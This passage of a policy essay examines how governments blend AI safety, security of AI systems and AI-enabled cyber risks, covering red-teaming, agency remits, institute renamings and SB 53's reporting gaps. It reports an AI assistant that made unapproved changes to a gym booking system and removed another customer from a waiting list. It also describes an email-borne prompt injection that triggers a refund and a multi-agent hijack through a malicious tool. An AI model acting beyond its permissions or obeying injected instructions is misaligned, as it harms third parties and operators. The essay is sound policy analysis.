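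| SB 53, incident reports | Only if someone dies or is injured | Loss of control and deception | Only catastrophic attacks without human oversight |
| Six agencies' guidance on agents | Covered throughout | "Behaviour risks" | Mostly left to other guidance |

### Words and methods with more than one use

Some languages use the same word for safety and security, such as 安全 (ānquán) in Chinese. In September 2024, a Chinese standards committee published a framework for AI risks with this word in its title. The official English title is *AI Safety Governance Framework*. The framework lists risks of all three kinds, including model theft, unreliable outputs and the use of AI for cyber attacks. An English reader who took "safety" in the title literally would not expect it to cover model theft or cyber attacks.

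German has the same difficulty with *Sicherheit*, which means both safety and security. Writers can make the meaning clear by adding to the shared word. The German version of the AI Act uses *Sicherheitsbauteil* for a safety component and *Cybersicherheit* for cyber security, and Chinese writers use 网络安全 for cyber security. A shared word therefore makes merging easier but does not force it. It also can't explain the guidance on agents or SB 53, because English has separate words for safety and security.

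Shared methods better explain those cases. In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make a system fail. Security specialists have long used it to find ways into networks, and AI developers now also use it to find harmful answers and unwanted behaviour. NIST, NSA and CISA's October 2026 guidance on control incidents, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, recommends that both people and AI systems red-team the controls on an agent. DSIT recommends using independent security testers to test systems against attacks, and the AI Act requires adversarial testing to find systemic risks.

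A single test can therefore turn up all three kinds of risk. Suppose the shop hires a red team to test its assistant. The team hides an instruction in an email and gets the assistant to pay a refund, which is a security risk to AI. The team also notices that the assistant promises customers a 90-day return period that does not exist, which is a safety risk. Finally, the team gets the assistant to write a convincing message for stealing bank passwords, which is a cyber risk from AI. All three would probably go into one report under the heading "red-team findings". The repair for the first would be a limit in the payment system, for the second a correction to how the assistant looks up the returns policy, and for the third a filter on what it will write.

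Many defences also help against more than one kind of risk. NIST, NSA and CISA advise operators to give agents only the access they need, restrict their network connections and build a way to stop them quickly. These measures would limit the damage whether an agent had been hijacked or had gone beyond its task unprompted. An agency recommending such controls can list each one once, and then has little reason to keep the risks separate.

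### Mixed remits and mixed events

Governments often assign AI risks to agencies that already do related work. NIST's cyber security staff and its AI centre jointly ran the May workshop, and an intelligence agency and a cyber defence agency helped write the October practices. In September 2026, US Senator Edward Markey introduced a bill to create a five-member board that would investigate major cyber incidents and emerging risks from AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. If Congress passes the bill, one board would have to cover both thefts of customer data and failures of AI systems that nobody attacked.

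Policy merges the three kinds of risk partly because cyber security agencies already have investigators, contacts in industry and a way to publish warnings quickly. Few countries have an equivalent body for AI malfunctions, so the public may first hear about a malfunction from a cyber security agency.

That happened in Australia in August 2026. ABC News reported that somebody's AI assistant had made unapproved changes in a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It had also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. The next day, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, published advice on the case. The agency treated the assistant's behaviour as an example of the misalignment described in the May guidance.

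The gym case is hard to put in one category. For the assistant's user it was a safety failure, because nobody had attacked the assistant. For the gym it was a breach of integrity, because an outsider had changed records without permission. The customer who lost a place on the waiting list had no connection with the assistant. The agency accordingly told individuals to supervise their agents and not to give them broad access, told providers of online services that agents might find and exploit their vulnerabilities, and referred organisations to its separate guidance on AI-enabled cyber attacks. The advice is sensible for each reader, but a single label for the case would have misled at least one of them.

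The Hugging Face break-in raised the same problem on a much larger scale. Agents make such cases more common because they can break into a computer system when they malfunction, rather than mostly producing a bad answer as a chatbot would.

US law adds to the overlap because its definition of a cybersecurity incident includes a violation of "security policies, security procedures, or acceptable use policies". NIST, NSA and CISA quote this definition beside their own definition of a control incident. The legal definition does not require the violator to be an attacker, or even a person. If an AI agent breaks its operator's security policy unprompted, the incident could therefore meet both definitions, even if the agent never leaves the operator's network.

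### Renamed institutes and renamed technology

The UK government changed the meaning of "AI security" two weeks after it published the code of practice. In his foreword to the January 2025 consultation response, Peter Kyle, the minister in charge of DSIT, promised to strengthen the AI Safety Institute. On 14 February, he renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks "with security implications", such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber attacks or commit fraud. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

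Most of the government's examples involve people misusing AI to harm others, so "security" in the institute's name mainly means the security of the public and the state. In the code, which came from the same department, "AI security" means protecting AI systems from attack. Someone who read only the two titles could reasonably assume the institute's main job was to enforce the code.

The institute studies all three kinds of risk, though its new name seems to cover only one. Kyle said the change of name would not change its work. In July 2025 the institute launched a £15 million fund for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend, which is a safety subject under almost any definition. It also worked on the poisoning experiments by Souly and colleagues, which concern attacks on AI systems.

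The American equivalent began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a name with neither "safety" nor "security" in it. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the name given in the October practices' author list. By then the NSA's AI Security Center had also become the Super Intelligence Security Center.

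The latest names follow the executive order on "super intelligence", which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. Under the order, the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the older terms, according to the text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. The motive appears to be public relations. A week earlier, Trump had argued that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. Hindustan Times links the order to a public backlash against AI and cites a poll in which 71% of people preferred stricter limits on the technology.

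The new term covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI. This is confusing because researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human. In the government's usage, the shop's assistant and a spam filter that uses machine learning are both super intelligences.

The order has limited legal effect. It changes no statute, places no duties on companies and does not require agencies to alter older documents, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). The order gave the president's science adviser until late November to propose a new legal definition, which only Congress could adopt. A narrower or broader definition would change which systems existing AI laws cover.

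So far, the order has not merged the three kinds of risk. NIST's November taxonomy still covers only attacks, and the October practices still separate control incidents from cybersecurity incidents. The main problem the order has caused is that these documents are harder to find. For example, NIST held a workshop on "AI incident management" in May, but the November report on it used the phrase "SI incident management". A search for either phrase may miss half the material. The British renaming did more to merge the risks, because it gave an established term a second meaning.

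### Whether merging does harm

Critics of merging can argue that reports might go to the wrong team, that people might mistake a secure system for a safe one, and that rules meant to stop misuse might leave model weights unprotected.

There is little evidence that reports are misdirected. The best public example is a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the police in Philadelphia on 18 July 2026. According to the Mitiga co-founder's article in TechRadar, nobody detected it for 72 days. The model had not broken into anything, so a police security team would have had no intrusion to find. The people who read the tips were best placed to notice, but they would have needed to know that an AI system might send one. A reporting system that went only through cyber security teams could easily have failed to reach them. But the article does not explain the delay or attribute it to merged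 categories.

Google's single reward table for abuse and security is evidence in favour of merging the two. It merges them only when reports come in, and experts can still sort the reports afterwards. If the shop gives its customers one address for "security" and another for "AI problems", most of them will have to guess which to use.

There is better evidence that people confuse secure systems with safe ones. Participants in NIST's workshop discussed the problem, which MeriTalk summarises as the risk that a technically secure system can still cause harm through wrong outputs, unsafe decisions or unintended actions. In the gym's case, for example, no attacker had compromised the assistant, as far as anyone has reported, so better security would not have helped the customer who lost a place. The shop would make the same mistake if it put "complies with the government's AI code of practice"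 on its website and customers took this to mean that the assistant's answers were reliable.

A law can combine safety and security requirements without letting a company use evidence for one to satisfy the other. Article 15 of the AI Act requires systems to be accurate and robust as well as secure. Under Article 42, a system with a recognised cyber security certificate is presumed to meet the security requirements, but only to the extent that the certificate covers them. The company still has to show that the system is accurate and robust.

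SB 53 is the most concrete example of a merged category that leaves a gap. Under the first item in its definition, developers have to report a theft of weights only if it results in death or injury. Most of the harm from a theft would come later, once the thief had removed the safeguards and used or sold the copy, and by then it might be impossible to connect an injury with the theft. If a foreign agency copied a developer's best model and kept the copy to itself, the developer would permanently lose control of the weights, but this item would not require it to tell California. The physical-injury condition makes sense for accidents, but the event that matters in a theft of weights is the copying.

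The rest of SB 53 partly fills the gap by requiring large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised transfer by insiders or outsiders. But developers choose the level of protection themselves, and a published description is weaker evidence than a report of what went wrong.

The gap also comes from how California wrote its definition, since a policy can combine the risks without leaving this gap. The EU combined safety and security at least as much as California did, in a single "Safety and Security" chapter of its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can use to show that they comply with Article 55. The chapter asks developers to report a serious cyber security breach, including the theft of weights, within five days, even if nobody is injured.

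Most rules against misuse depend on keeping the model's weights secure. A government worried about AI-written malware might require developers to train models to refuse, filter their answers and check customers' identities, but none of these measures would constrain someone who stole the weights. A policy that treats security as a separate subject, for another department to handle later, could neglect it as badly as one that merges security with misuse.

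### The case for managing the risks together

Qi and colleagues argued in 2024 that AI risk management must include both safety and security, because a developer who considers only one will miss failures that begin with the other. The history of American medical device rules supports their argument, because treating safety and security separately left a gap in those rules. California's combined treatment also left a gap.

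The May guidance on agents gives a more recent, hypothetical example. A small flaw makes a group of agents replan the same task and pass it back and forth until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then partially fail and produce false outputs, which the others accept as true. In this state, one agent picks a malicious tool, which feeds hostile instructions back into the system and gives an attacker access to sensitive data. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe the result as failures of availability, integrity and confidentiality that do not come from any single bug. To explain the incident, a safety team that saw the false outputs and a security team that saw the malicious tool would need each other's findings.

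In the same guidance, the agencies advise organisations to handle AI security within their existing cyber security frameworks and not as "a separate or standalone discipline", because the distinction between AI and non-AI security risks "increasingly disappears". The Ray and Langflow attacks support combining these two kinds of security. But people could easily misuse the passage in this debate, because it doesn't cover whether a hallucination is a security problem. The UK code also combines the two kinds of security, and DSIT still kept safety largely out of it.

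Separate documents also have drawbacks. In the UK consultation, a small minority of respondents were confused by the number of cyber security codes that DSIT was producing, which included separate codes for AI, software and corporate governance. A company that also had to follow separate rules on AI safety and on AI-enabled attacks would have more to read and more chances to wrongly assume that something was covered elsewhere.

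Separating safety from security can also leave out protections that both need. The October practices cover agents that misbehave without an attacker. The TechRadar article criticizes the practices for having operators monitor the model, the software around it, the host machine and the network, but not the accounts and access tokens through which a deployed agent acts. Security teams often check accounts first when they suspect an intruder, and an agent that exceeds its limits will usually do so through an account too.

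The stronger argument is for combining the work but keeping the labels separate. The shop needs one place to report problems, one set of logs and one person with the authority to switch the assistant off, because in the first hour nobody will know whether an attacker is involved. It needs separate labels once it starts looking for causes, because different causes need different fixes. Governments also need the labels for their statistics. If a country counts stolen weights and wrong medical answers together as "AI safety incidents", it can't tell from a rise in the total whether to pay for better security or better testing.

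Workshop participants similarly asked NIST for consistent terms for classifying incidents and common formats for reporting them, according to ExecutiveGov. They also said that shutting down a single machine may not contain a compromised agent, because the agent can act through many connected services. Responders would have to withdraw its permissions instead, which would work equally well against an agent that had gone wrong without being attacked.

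Shared records also create a security risk. An investigator needs an agent's prompts, outputs and tool use to tell a hijacking from a malfunction, but these records can contain customers' private information. This conflict also came up at the workshop, according to MeriTalk. If the shop keeps every conversation for a year in case it has to investigate one, an intruder could steal them all. It could reduce the risk by removing card numbers and addresses before storage, and by deleting records after a few months unless someone has reported a problem.
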